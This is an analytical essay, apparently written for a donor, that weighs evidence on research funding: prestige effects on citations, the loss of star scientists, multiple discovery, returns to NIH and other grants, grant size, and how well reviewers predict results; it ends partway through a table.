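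The effect can give equally good papers very unequal citation counts. Suppose two such papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. After a hundred new citations, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, so there is a 22 per cent chance that one paper has received at least 90 of them. If authors had instead chosen by tossing a coin, a split that lopsided would almost never happen. Someone who saw only the lopsided totals would conclude that one paper was far better.

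In a 2013 study that Nintil reviews, Azoulay and co-authors examined whether real citations work like this. They took papers that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them as investigators, and compared these with similar papers by scientists who were not appointed. The appointment couldn't have improved a paper already in print, so any extra citations had to come from prestige.

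The average gain was about one citation per paper. Papers published two or more years before the appointment gained nothing. Those from the year just before it gained about three citations, but most of that advantage faded over the following decade. Younger scientists benefited more. This suggests that readers took the appointment as a sign that a little-known scientist's recent work was sound, and didn't need one for older work they had already judged.

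Winning a Nobel prize doesn't seem to increase citations much either. The Coles found that physicists who won between 1957 and 1961 had an average of 42 citations in the 1961 index, while those who would win over the next few years had 62. The average for other scientists was 5.5. The future laureates were highly cited before the prize could have helped them, though they may have had more citations than past winners because they were at a more active stage of their careers. A 2020 study by Li and co-authors found that citations per paper fell by about 11 per cent after the prize, as laureates moved into new topics, and later recovered.

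However, future laureates may have had famous supervisors and posts at the best universities long before they won. Comparing citations before and after an award can't detect an advantage that began in graduate school. Zuckerman recalls studies showing that eminent sponsors, prestigious departments and being a man helped scientists' careers beyond what their work could explain, especially before they had established their own records. Early success was then closely linked to later success.

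Prestige may matter more for money and jobs than for citations. Bol and co-authors (2018) studied a Dutch grant scheme for young scientists. Eight years after the awards, the winners had received about three times as much funding as the unsuccessful applicants and were twice as likely to be full professors. Between 10 and 26 per cent of the effect arose because unsuccessful applicants were less likely to apply for more money. Nintil points out that even the scientists just above and just below the cut-off differed by almost a standard deviation in their publication records, so some of the gap may reflect earlier differences.

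Extra money can then give one scientist a better record than another of equal ability, as some of McGill's commenters suggested. If that happens often, some scientists near the funding cut-off could do much better than they have so far, and a donor can still fund them.

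## Whether leading scientists can be replaced

A scientist's record doesn't show what would have happened without that scientist. If progress depends on the insight of particular people, a field should slow down when it loses one of them. If leading scientists were mostly first to reach results that others were close to, someone else should soon do the work. Sudden deaths, the Nazi purge of German universities and the wartime bombing of the same universities come close to an experiment that tests this.

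### The co-authors of scientists who died

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 eminent American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. They identified the 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. Colleagues can't prepare for a sudden death, and there is no reason to expect such deaths mainly in fields that were already about to decline.

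The 112 stars who died had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools, or about 47 each. The economists matched nearly every co-author with a similar scientist who had worked with a living star. They then compared how much the two scientists in each pair published before and after the death, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

The output of the dead scientists' co-authors fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. Part of the drop was papers they would have written with the star, but their other work also fell, by 5.3 per cent. Their output declined over three or four years and never recovered, so grief is an unlikely explanation. The loss is surprisingly large given that most of them had barely worked with the star. On average they had written fewer than three papers together, the last nine years earlier.

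A 5.3 per cent fall in output across 47 co-authors equals the output of about two and a half established scientists, on top of the papers the star would have published. A donor who values a leading researcher only by her own papers will therefore undervalue her.

Money could replace a star scientist's help with winning grants more easily than the star's ideas. If stars mainly helped their co-authors to get grants, a star's death would just move the grants to other scientists. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars mainly helped in this way. Co-authors' output did not fall significantly more when the star had sat on a grant panel at the NIH or had been unusually well funded. It did fall more for co-authors who worked on very similar subjects to the star, by about 17 per cent compared with 6 or 7 for the rest. It also fell more when the star was among the most cited, by about 11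 per cent compared with 3. The economists concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. That seems the best reading, although both differences are only on the border of statistical significance.

### Outsiders move in

Co-authors are only part of a field, and other people may do more when co-authors do less. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin counted everyone working on the same topics. They used 452 deaths, this time including expected ones. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the five years before the death, they used software to compare titles, abstracts and subject keywords and find the most closely related papers by anyone. They treated each set of papers as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 similar ones that had not.

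After a star scientist's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The rise was larger in number of papers, because collaborators had been writing only about 11 per cent of them. A subfield with a hundred papers a year would lose about two from collaborators and gain about eight from other people. The direct estimate of the overall change is a rise of 5.2 per cent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

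The extra papers were good, at least by citations. Non-collaborators wrote 38 per cent more papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent in biomedicine, but no more that ended up in the least cited quarter. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the subfield's earlier papers.

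Most of the stars probably did not keep outsiders out by controlling grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous expert. Newcomers arrived mainly in the subfields of the most cited stars. Within those subfields, they did not arrive in significant numbers where many of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These last two comparisons are correlations, so they can't establish the cause.

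The paper's title refers to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The results fit this remark only loosely, because most of the effect came from leading scientists who died relatively young, and the deaths of older ones made little difference.

These findings do not show that star scientists are dispensable. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so a subfield where everyone else publishes slightly more may still be worse off. The newcomers could also build on whatever the star had discovered over a career of perhaps thirty years. The comparison is with the last years of that career, not with a field that had never had the star. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they wrote these papers instead of papers on other topics. That may not matter to someone who cares about only one problem, but science as a whole gained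 few papers, if any.

A donor might get some of the same benefit while a field's dominant scientist is still alive by paying able outsiders to enter that field.

### Losing people and losing buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many of their buildings. Some departments lost a large share of their staff or premises and others lost almost nothing, for reasons that had little to do with how well their research was going.

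*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the dismissals and the bombing to compare the value of scientists with that of physical capital. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10 per cent of its physical capital. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the dismissals did lasting damage, which was much worse where a department had lost its star scientists.

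Money can rebuild a laboratory within a few years, but it evidently couldn't replace the scientists these departments had lost. The loss to a department may be much greater than the loss to science, however, so this may be weaker evidence than it seems that progress depends on a few individuals. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research. The physicist Max Born, for example, went on working in Britain after he left Göttingen. A department without its best people may also struggle to attract good successors, who take jobs elsewhere and make their discoveries there. The department can then stay behind for decades even if no discovery is delayed.

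The comparison with buildings may not hold today either. A university in the 1930s could do leading research in mathematics or theoretical physics with a library and some offices. Destroying a tenth of the equipment might matter far more in a field that now depends on particle accelerators or large computers.

In another study of the dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger asked what happened to the scientists who stayed. Professors who lost excellent colleagues from their own department did no worse, although the quality of their co-authors mattered a great deal. The results on sudden deaths agree, since co-authors at the star's own institution suffered no more than those elsewhere. Apparently a great scientist does little for established researchers in the same department who don't work with them. But the quality of the local faculty mattered a lot for how doctoral students turned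 out. A donor who pays for average researchers to join a brilliant scientist's department should therefore expect much more if they are that scientist's students or collaborators.

### Discoveries made more than once

All these studies measure the output of papers, which doesn't show whether someone else would have had a particular insight. The best historical evidence on that is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently discover the same thing.

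The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that discoveries are normally multiples, meaning that more than one scientist makes them independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiples. Most involved two discoverers, but two involved nine. Merton thought that many discoveries credited to one person, which he called singletons, would have been multiples if other scientists had not stopped working on them after the first publication. Scientists who rush to publish for fear of being beaten also seem to expect that others would make the same discovery.

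Merton still thought that a genius does what a whole crowd of lesser scientists would have done separately. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, made at least thirty-two discoveries that thirty other people also made between them. At $110,000 each, thirty scientists would cost $3.3 million a year. That is only a rough guide to the cost of replacing Kelvin. It may be too low, because the thirty included Helmholtz and Rayleigh, whom average researchers could not have replaced, or too high, because each of the thirty also did plenty of other work.

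Derek Price, whose views on the growth of science Cole and Meyer tested, turned Merton's figures into a model. In it, a thousand blindfolded men each reach up and take hold of one of a thousand apples on a tree at random. On average, 37 per cent of the apples are left alone, 37 per cent are held by one man, and 26 per cent are held by two or more. If one man had stayed at home, there would have been a 63 per cent chance that somebody else took hold of his apple. The table compares the model, scaled to give the same number of pairs, with Merton's count.

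| Independent discoverers | Price's model | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 60 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits well until the last row, where there are about four times as many real cases as it predicts. Historians may have been more likely to notice the spectacular ones. But the same excess would also appear if some discoveries were much easier to reach than others. In that case, the 63 per cent is an average and may be far too high for the hard ones.

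A more serious problem with counting multiples is that the count favours discoveries that were nearly ready, because a second person can make a discovery independently only before hearing about the first. Suppose news takes two years to reach everyone. The chance of a multiple is 86 per cent if the next discoverer would on average have needed one more year, but 6 per cent if they would have needed thirty. If a science had equal numbers of both kinds of discovery, 93 per cent of its multiples would be of the one-year kind. A historian who had only the list of multiples would conclude that nearly all discoveries were about to be made anyway, when only half were.

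Historians also have to decide what counts as the same discovery. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn named twelve people who had grasped important parts of the idea of energy conservation by about 1850, but he stressed that they had not all said the same thing. If a field needed the one complete version, most of the twelve could not have replaced its author.

### Quarks and peas

Murray Gell-Mann, the Coles' example of a scientist who would be hard to replace, proposed quarks at the beginning of 1964. Within weeks, George Zweig, a young physicist at the European laboratory CERN, had independently written up the same idea, calling the particles "aces". If Gell-Mann had dropped the subject that winter, physics would have lost very little time.

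Physics might have lost more if Gell-Mann had never become a physicist, because both quark proposals built on a way of classifying particles that he had worked out in 1961. Yuval Ne'eman had found the same classification independently, so physicists might have reached quarks fairly soon even without Gell-Mann, though this gets harder to judge with each step removed from the history.

Gregor Mendel is a much better candidate for a scientist ahead of everyone else. He published his laws of inheritance, based on years of breeding peas, in 1866. Hardly anyone noticed until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results. Because biologists had largely ignored Mendel, we can estimate that the field took roughly thirty-four years to get there without him. It may have needed longer, since it isn't certain that de Vries reached his conclusions before reading Mendel's paper.

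If news of Mendel's work had spread normally, biologists would have built on his laws from the 1860s, and history books would list him as the sole discoverer. Nobody could then have told whether, without him, someone else would have found the laws six months later or thirty-four years later. Other discoveries credited to one person may also have come only months, or as much as decades, before someone else would have made them.

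Mendel's case also suggests that a field needs more than the right person having the right idea. He published his idea, but biology got almost nothing from it for a generation. A few competent people paid to read obscure papers and repeat the surprising experiments might have saved much of that time, even if none of them could have made his discovery.

### How much later

A donor needs to know how much later a discovery would have come without a particular scientist. She learns little by asking whether the scientist is replaceable in principle, because nearly every true result would presumably turn up eventually. If a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year and someone else would have found it three years later, its discoverer saved 30,000 lives, even if the treatment goes on to save many more.

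Hiring more average researchers can make up for the loss of an extraordinary one. In the earlier calculation with independent chances, a hundred average researchers took 10.5 years on average to find the insight. Adding someone with fifty times the average chance cuts the wait to 7.1 years, so losing that person delays the insight by about three and a half years. Hiring another fifty average researchers, for about $5.5 million a year, would make up the loss. But if average researchers have no chance of finding the insight, the field will have to wait for the next exceptional person however much it spends.

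A delay of three and a half years may hardly matter if little happens in the meantime. A proof of an old conjecture in pure mathematics is usually about as valuable in 2040 as in 2037. Delay matters much more when there is a deadline, because a vaccine that arrives after the epidemic has passed saves nobody. Suppose a leading scientist would solve a problem now, and the next person to solve it would take *T* years on average, with the same chance of success each year. If the field loses the leading scientist, the chance that it misses a deadline *D* years away is e^(−*D*/*T*).

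| Average wait for the next discoverer | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 years | 61% | 14% |
| 30 years | 85% | 51% |

The same person can therefore be nearly indispensable to a field with five years left, but helpful rather than essential to one with twenty. Nobody knows *T* in advance; physicists in 1963, for example, could not have known that it was a few weeks for quarks.

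A donor can still reduce *T* without knowing what it is, provided the people she pays have some chance of making the discovery. If the next discoverer would take ten years on average, doubling the number of equally capable people working on the problem cuts the average to five. If the leading scientist is lost, the doubling also lowers the chance of missing a five-year deadline from 61 per cent to 37 per cent. In a field that relies heavily on one person, hiring others insures against that loss, and it may be worth the money even if that person is likely to solve the problem first.

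## What additional grants have bought

Funding agencies rarely give out grants at random to test their effect. But they often run out of money partway down a list of good applications, and they give some scientists far larger grants than others. Economists and other researchers have used these differences to estimate what an extra grant, or an extra dollar, adds.

### Just above and just below the line

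NIH reviewers score applications, and officials fund them roughly in order of score, best first, until the budget runs out. Applicants just above the cutoff for funding are probably about as able as those just below it, so if those above it then publish more, the grant is the most likely reason. Comparing all winners with all losers would be much less fair, because the winners tend to have been better scientists already.

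Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. Officials sometimes fund applications out of order, and people who miss out can apply again, so scoring above the funding line makes a grant more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The calculation has to allow for this. For example, if scoring above the line raises the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points and output by half a paper, the grant adds one paper. They found that a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

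If one extra paper is a 7 per cent increase, these scientists would have published about fourteen papers without the grant. They could hardly have done that without other money. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to competition among funders, which often lets a scientist who narrowly misses an NIH grant get support elsewhere. This makes the effect of money look smaller than it is. Suppose $1.7 million buys five papers, but the unsuccessful applicant replaces 80 per cent of it from other sources. The winner then has only $340,000 more to spend and publishes one more paper. The comparison would give the same result if unsuccessful applicants found no other funding and money were nearly useless.

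When a losing applicant replaces the NIH money with a charity's grant, somebody further down the charity's list goes without, and may in turn take a grant from someone else. Eventually the shortage reaches a person who can't replace the money, but that person may never have applied to the NIH and so wouldn't appear in the comparison. One paper per $1.7 million therefore probably underestimates what extra money adds to science.

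If a donor pays a researcher whom another funder would have supported, that funder can support the next person on its list instead, so her donation in effect pays for that person. This may suit her if the next person works on the same problem. But if the other funder supports all of biology, she could be paying for research on something else.

Comparisons in other countries have also found modest effects or none. Benavente and co-authors (2012) found that grants from Chile's national research fund affected the number of papers but not their quality. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) found no difference in the number of articles by winners and losers of a Russian competition in medicine. But only 24 of the 149 more junior applicants and 22 of the 41 more senior ones won, far too few to detect an effect of 7 per cent.

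### More money for a research area

Counting everything that comes out of a research area avoids much of the problem that losing applicants may get money elsewhere. However, agencies spend more on areas that look promising, and companies invest in the same areas, so patents there might have increased anyway. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. The committees that rank applications specialise in kinds of science, while the institutes that pay for them mostly specialise in diseases. An application can succeed because the others before its committee were weak, while an equally good one on another disease faces stronger competition and fails. Some areas therefore get more money than others for reasons largely unrelated to their prospects.

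Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net 2.7 more patents held by companies, or one for every $3.7 million. That $3.7 million would pay for about 34 years of a researcher's time at $110,000 a year. At that rate of patenting, the engineer's $220,000 would buy about a seventeenth of a patent.

This is close to the marginal return a donor needs to know, but testing whether returns are linear would require comparing what the first extra $10 million produced with what the second produced.

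### The grants that reviewers liked least

An agency with less money would presumably cut the applications with the worst scores. If those grants are nearly as useful as the rest, returns fall slowly as funding grows. Matt Clancy, an economist, tested this with Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, and summarised the work in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025). They used review scores to identify the bottom 40 per cent of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, then looked for connections between these grants and later drugs.

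The sample was 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023, and their patents, according to Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025). The table uses figures from Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research*. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Connection to the drug | Any NIH grant | A grant from the bottom 40% | Ratio |
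|---|---|---|---|
| A patent cites research that the grant supported | 59.4% of drugs | 51.4% of drugs | 87% |
| A patent acknowledges the grant directly | 7.1% of drugs | 2.5% of drugs | 35% |

The top row drew attention. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life changing medicines* reported that more than half of the drugs had a connection to research that the NIH would probably have cut. A patent may cite a paper as background, so this doesn't mean that half of the drugs would not exist without that research. A patent that cites several NIH-funded papers will probably cite at least one from the bottom 40 per cent. If it cites four at random, the chance is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent, the same as the ratio in the table.

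The bottom row is more useful for judging returns. About forty of the drugs have a patent that acknowledges NIH money, and about fourteen of those drugs have a patent that acknowledges a low-scoring grant. If low-scoring grants had been as productive as the others and of similar size, we would expect about sixteen. On these figures, a dollar spent on the bottom 40 per cent of grants was about 80 per cent as likely to lead directly to a drug as a dollar spent on the rest.

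That would be a slow decline. But with only forty drugs, the true share from low-scoring grants could easily be anywhere between 20 and 50 per cent, so those grants might have been anything from less than half as productive as the others to more productive than them. The sample also leaves out vaccines, diagnostics, medical devices and biologics, which are drugs made from living organisms. And if low-scoring grants did do nearly as well as the rest, that may be because reviewers can't rank proposals accurately, not because the applicants were equally good.

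Some scientists who lost NIH grants would have found other support, as Jacob and Lefgren's unsuccessful applicants apparently did. But a 40 per cent cut would have made other support much harder to find, because thousands of people would have been looking for it at once.

### One large grant or several small ones

A funder with a fixed budget can give a few people a lot or many people a little. Studies of this choice usually fit a curve in which a scientist's results are proportional to *F*^*b*, where *F* is the size of the grant. A scientist with twice the grant produces twice as much if *b* is 1, but only 41 per cent more if *b* is 0.5.

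Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated *b* for 374 scientists who received grants in 2002 from NSERC, the main Canadian funder of natural science and engineering. They counted the papers each scientist published from 2003 to 2006 and the citations those papers had received by 2012. The table uses their curves to compare one large grant with four grants a quarter of the size. Splitting the large grant into four multiplies the total output by 4^(1−*b*).

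| Discipline | *b* for papers | Papers, four small grants against one large | *b* for citations | Citations, four small grants against one large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 | 2.3 times as many | 0.76 | 1.4 times as many |
| Chemistry | 0.84 | 1.2 times as many | 1.14 | 0.8 times as many |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 | 2.3 times as many | 0.73 | 1.5 times as many |

In animal biology, for example, a scientist with a grant four times as large as another's publishes about 1.7 times as many papers (4^0.40), while four scientists with the smaller grant together publish four times as many. The advantage of splitting the money is less certain for citations. None of the three exponents for citations differs significantly from 1, so proportional returns are also consistent with the data.

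If only the best work counts, a scientist's most cited paper matters more. Fortin and Currie compared one scientist who had twice the average funding with two who had average funding. The better-funded scientist's most cited paper should receive 58 per cent more citations than that of either scientist alone, but on average 14 per cent fewer than the most cited paper from the pair. The two smaller grants also produce 20 per cent more highly cited papers than the larger one.

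This happens because scientists with the same funding differ so much. Funding explains at most 28 per cent of the variation in any of Fortin and Currie's measures, so a second attempt by someone else is worth more than doubling the resources for the first. This fits the earlier model, in which a field uses only its best result, and suggests that strong-link problems can be a reason to fund more people.

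Fortin and Currie may still have underestimated the effect of money, because scientists have other resources. Unrecorded funding distorts the curve even if everyone gets the same amount, whereas Fortin and Currie thought it would change their conclusions only if scientists with small NSERC grants got more of it than those with large ones. Suppose everyone has $60,000 a year from elsewhere and publishes in proportion to total spending. A scientist with a $30,000 grant then has $90,000 to spend, and one with a $60,000 grant has $120,000. The second has twice the grant but publishes only a third more papers, which gives a *b* of 0.42 even though returns are linear.

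The estimate of *b* can also be too high if better scientists win larger grants, because some of their additional papers are then due to ability. Following the same people over time can reduce this bias. When Fortin and Currie did so, the scientists whose funding rose between the two periods had not, on average, increased their output. Past output predicted later output much better than changes in funding did.

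The most important resource missing from the curve is the professor, whose salary Canadian universities generally pay. The grants cover students, supplies and fieldwork, so a small grant buys part of a trained scientist's work without paying the scientist's salary. The engineer's $110,000 has to cover a whole salary, so she can't expect the returns that NSERC gets from a $30,000 grant. If she can find professors who would switch to her problem in exchange for an assistant, funding them may be a better use of her money than hiring full-time researchers.

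### When a few people change the answer

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied a much larger group of 12,720 researchers in Québec. Between 1998 and 2012, the group received 8.1 billion Canadian dollars in grants. About a fifth of the researchers received none, while in health and social science the best-funded fifth received 80 per cent of the money.

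Mongeon and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve twice, the second time without outliers, such as people who had enormous grants and published little. The table gives *b* for the number of articles and for the number among the most cited tenth in their speciality.

| Field | Articles, everyone | Articles, without outliers | Top-cited articles, everyone | Top-cited articles, without outliers |
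|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

In natural sciences and engineering, the second fit leaves out only 60 of 3,142 researchers. Researchers with twice the funding have 18 per cent more top-cited articles when everyone is included, but 133 per cent more when the 60 are left out. The first result would support small grants, and the second would support concentrating the money. In the other five pairs of estimates in the table, *b* is below 1 in both fits, but in most pairs the two values differ a lot. Researchers with no funding add to the uncertainty, because zero has no logarithm and the fit depends on which number replaces it.

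The figures for the best-funded researchers may be weaker evidence against large grants than they appear. The top twenty in natural sciences and engineering received 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published 5 times as many papers. In health, the top twenty received 27 times as much and published 6 times as many. But Mongeon and colleagues found that many of these people were deans or heads of department, and suspected that some had lent their reputations to applications and left the money for others to spend. If so, the low output per dollar in these cases reflects whose name was on the application more than the returns to research.

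In a smoothed version of the data, output rises quickly up to about 50,000 Canadian dollars a year and more slowly after that. In natural sciences and engineering, output starts to fall at around 300,000. Fortin and Currie saw no plateau, but the grants they studied were much smaller. They cite a study by Jeremy Berg in which the output of NIH-funded scientists levelled off at around $700,000 a year in funding.

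All these estimates measure the effect of giving more money to the same person, whereas the dispute over average researchers is about paying for more people. Even if *b* is 0.5 for every laboratory, a funder who doubles the number of equally good laboratories doubles the output. According to Mongeon and colleagues, a study of 720 American bioscientists found that 10 per cent more money for a laboratory brought only 7.5 per cent more articles. They also cite a 1981 comparison of whole universities in which papers rose roughly in line with research spending in eleven fields. Both findings can be true if richer universities mostly use the extra money to employ more scientists. Diminishing returns to large grants therefore support paying for average researchers, as long as there are capable ones left to fund.

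### Grants and new topics

Citations are a poor guide to originality, since new topics often take years to attract attention. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) instead used the standard subject terms that librarians attach to biomedical papers. They called a term an emerging keyword if it was among the 5 per cent whose use grew fastest in a given year. They called an emerging keyword highly successful if, ten years later, papers used it at least ten times as often and more than a hundred times in total.

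They matched these keywords to 182,810 grants that Japanese scientists in biology and medicine received between 1991 and 2013. Scientists with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords, but not in proportion to the money. The number of highly successful keywords per scientist rose with grant size up to 50 million yen and then fell. Grants below 5 million yen (about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar) had the best results per yen.

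However, the method used to compare results per yen tends to favour small grants. Ohniwa and colleagues divided everything that the lead scientists published in the six years after a grant began by the size of the grant, without subtracting what they would have published anyway. A scientist might, for example, use 12 emerging keywords in six years without any grant. If a grant of 1 million yen added half a keyword and a grant of 10 million added five, each yen would have the same effect. But the calculation would give 12.5 keywords per million yen for the small grant and 1.7 for the large one, making the small grant look about seven times as effective.

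Ohniwa and colleagues also counted only the lead scientist's papers. A large grant may support several teams, and this method excludes any papers those teams publish without the lead scientist. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the results against larger grants.

One of their findings doesn't depend on these totals. Scientists who received a grant for "specially promoted research", one of the most prestigious kinds, had produced more highly successful keywords in the three years before the grant than in either of the two three-year periods after it. The funder seems to have rewarded past successes. A donor who waits for proof that a researcher is exceptional may make the same mistake.

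### Larger groups and shared costs

A donor can also make an existing group larger. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews earlier studies and reports that groups seem to need around five to eight members to work well, but it finds no conclusive evidence that growing beyond that makes them more efficient. Group size did not correlate with productivity among Norwegian microbiologists in the 1990s, and a later analysis of British research units found no relation between size and either productivity or citations.

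These results give little reason to expect that a ninth member would make a group worse or much better. If the threshold is real, the engineer might do more good by paying for two people to join a group of four than by supporting two people working alone. But the studies cover laboratories, where members share equipment and techniques, and a mathematician may need fewer than seven colleagues.

The case for concentrating money is strongest where research needs expensive equipment that can't be bought in parts. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review from 2025, gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples. Dividing the money evenly among a hundred astronomers would leave them all without a telescope, and a curve fitted to individual biologists' grants would not show this problem. The review also mentions the argument that the best scientists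 may lose motivation if they get no more than everyone else.

Part of any grant pays for buildings and administration. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* (2025) compared 5,143 American mental-health grants from 2012 to 2023 and found that each 10 per cent increase in the rate of these indirect costs was associated with 0.3 more publications per grant and 20 per cent higher odds of a patent. But universities with high rates may also have better laboratories and stronger applicants, so the correlation is no reason for a donor to prefer expensive institutions, though it is some reason to doubt that overheads are pure waste.

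### Longer support with fewer conditions

The terms of a grant may matter as much as its size. NIH grantees face short review cycles, have to say in advance what they will produce, and risk losing their funding if a project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds researchers instead of particular projects and gives them more time and freedom.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared the institute's investigators with NIH grantees who had similarly strong records, giving more weight to the grantees who most resembled the investigators. It compared how each group's work changed over time. If investigators went from one major paper a year to three while the grantees went from one to two, the estimated effect of the appointment would be one extra paper a year. The paper found that investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than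 the grantees and moved into new lines of research.

Prestige probably explains little of the difference, because an appointment added only about one citation to each paper an investigator had already published, as described earlier. The institute may also have chosen people who were about to do something remarkable. This is harder to rule out, since interviewers and referees may notice promise that doesn't yet appear in a publication record. The investigators also had generous funding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of freedom from that of money.

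A donor can still offer longer support without increasing her budget. With $1.1 million, she could pay ten researchers for one year or two researchers for five. If each researcher has the same chance of success every year, the two plans are equally good, because both buy ten years of work. Funding ten people gives her more variety, while funding two for longer lets them start on problems that would take more than a year. Annual funding also lets her drop people who do badly, but after a year she will have learned little about those working on long problems.

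### Papers and solutions

Most of this evidence comes from biology and medicine, partly because the data are good. Sampat explains in *Taking Stock* that researchers can trace public money from grants to papers to patents to approved drugs, and that patents are probably a better measure of innovation in the life sciences than elsewhere. Few unsolved theoretical problems leave such records. The fields where economists can best measure returns also have working methods and frequent feedback, the conditions in which Ortega expected average scientists to be most useful.

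Mongeon and colleagues suggest that funding as many researchers as possible makes major discoveries more likely, because chance plays a part in them. This follows if every researcher has some chance of making one, but people in this debate dispute that assumption, and counts of papers can't settle it.

Two hypothetical fields each publish 1,000 papers a year, and in both, 10 per cent more money brings 10 per cent more papers. In the first, every paper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the field's main problem, so the chance of a solution in a given year is 9.5 per cent. In the second, the chance is also 9.5 per cent, but it comes entirely from five people who already have all the money they can use. An economist who counted papers would find proportional returns in both fields, even though spending 10 per cent more raises the chance of a solution to 10.4 per cent in the first and leaves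 it unchanged in the second.

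## Whether funders can find and recruit the right people

In the second of those fields, extra money would help if a sixth person with the same ability existed and a funder could find and hire them. A donor may be unable to tell that person apart from hundreds of others who sound just as convincing. Or she may know whom she wants to hire but be turned down.

### What a rich patron can't judge

John Wentworth thinks money does little to help a buyer find the right person unless the buyer already understands the subject. He argued this in 2020 in "What Money Cannot Buy" and developed it in "When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth". In his example, somebody alive today may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos could easily pay them, but thousands of other people also claim to know, many of them sincerely, and he can't tell who is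 right.

His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. The king could afford any treatment in Europe, but to benefit from this one he would have had to pick it out from the remedies of countless faith healers and quacks.

Wentworth compares money and knowledge to the nitrogen and hydrogen that make ammonia. Someone with tonnes of nitrogen and a few grams of hydrogen can't make more ammonia by adding nitrogen. He thinks knowledge becomes the scarce ingredient at an income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which would include anyone who can give away $220,000. One reader pointed out that the essay makes a weak claim, that a rich person can run short of things money doesn't buy, and a strong one, that knowledge is then the main or only thing missing.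 The weak claim is hard to deny, but the strong one needs more evidence than a few striking examples.

The smallpox example also supports Wentworth less than it seems to, because a cruder protection already existed, and a patron could judge it by counting deaths, without understanding medicine. Doctors had been inoculating people with material from smallpox sores for decades. In the Boston epidemic of 1721, about 2 per cent of those inoculated died, compared with about 14 per cent of those who caught smallpox naturally. Louis XVI had himself inoculated within weeks of his grandfather's death.

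Even without a track record, an outsider can sometimes test an expert. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a colour-blind person who wants to know whether two balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the supposed expert whether he swapped them. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time, so the chance of passing ten rounds by luck is 1 in 1,024.

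That test works because the colour-blind person already knows the answer to his question, but a donor choosing between approaches to an unsolved problem doesn't know which one is right. She may not even know which questions matter, and that may be what she most needs an expert to tell her.

### How well expert reviewers predict

A donor who can't judge research herself can pay experts to do it, as the NIH does. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied how well NIH reviewers predict results, using 137,215 standard research grants from 1980 to 2008. Each application had a percentile score, with 0 the best and 100 the worst. All of the applications were funded, so the differences in what the researchers produced can't be explained by some winning a grant and others not.

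The table shows how much less a grant produced if its score was one standard deviation worse, or about ten points.

| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Review committee, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also experience, past grants, university and demographics | 7.3% | 14.8% |

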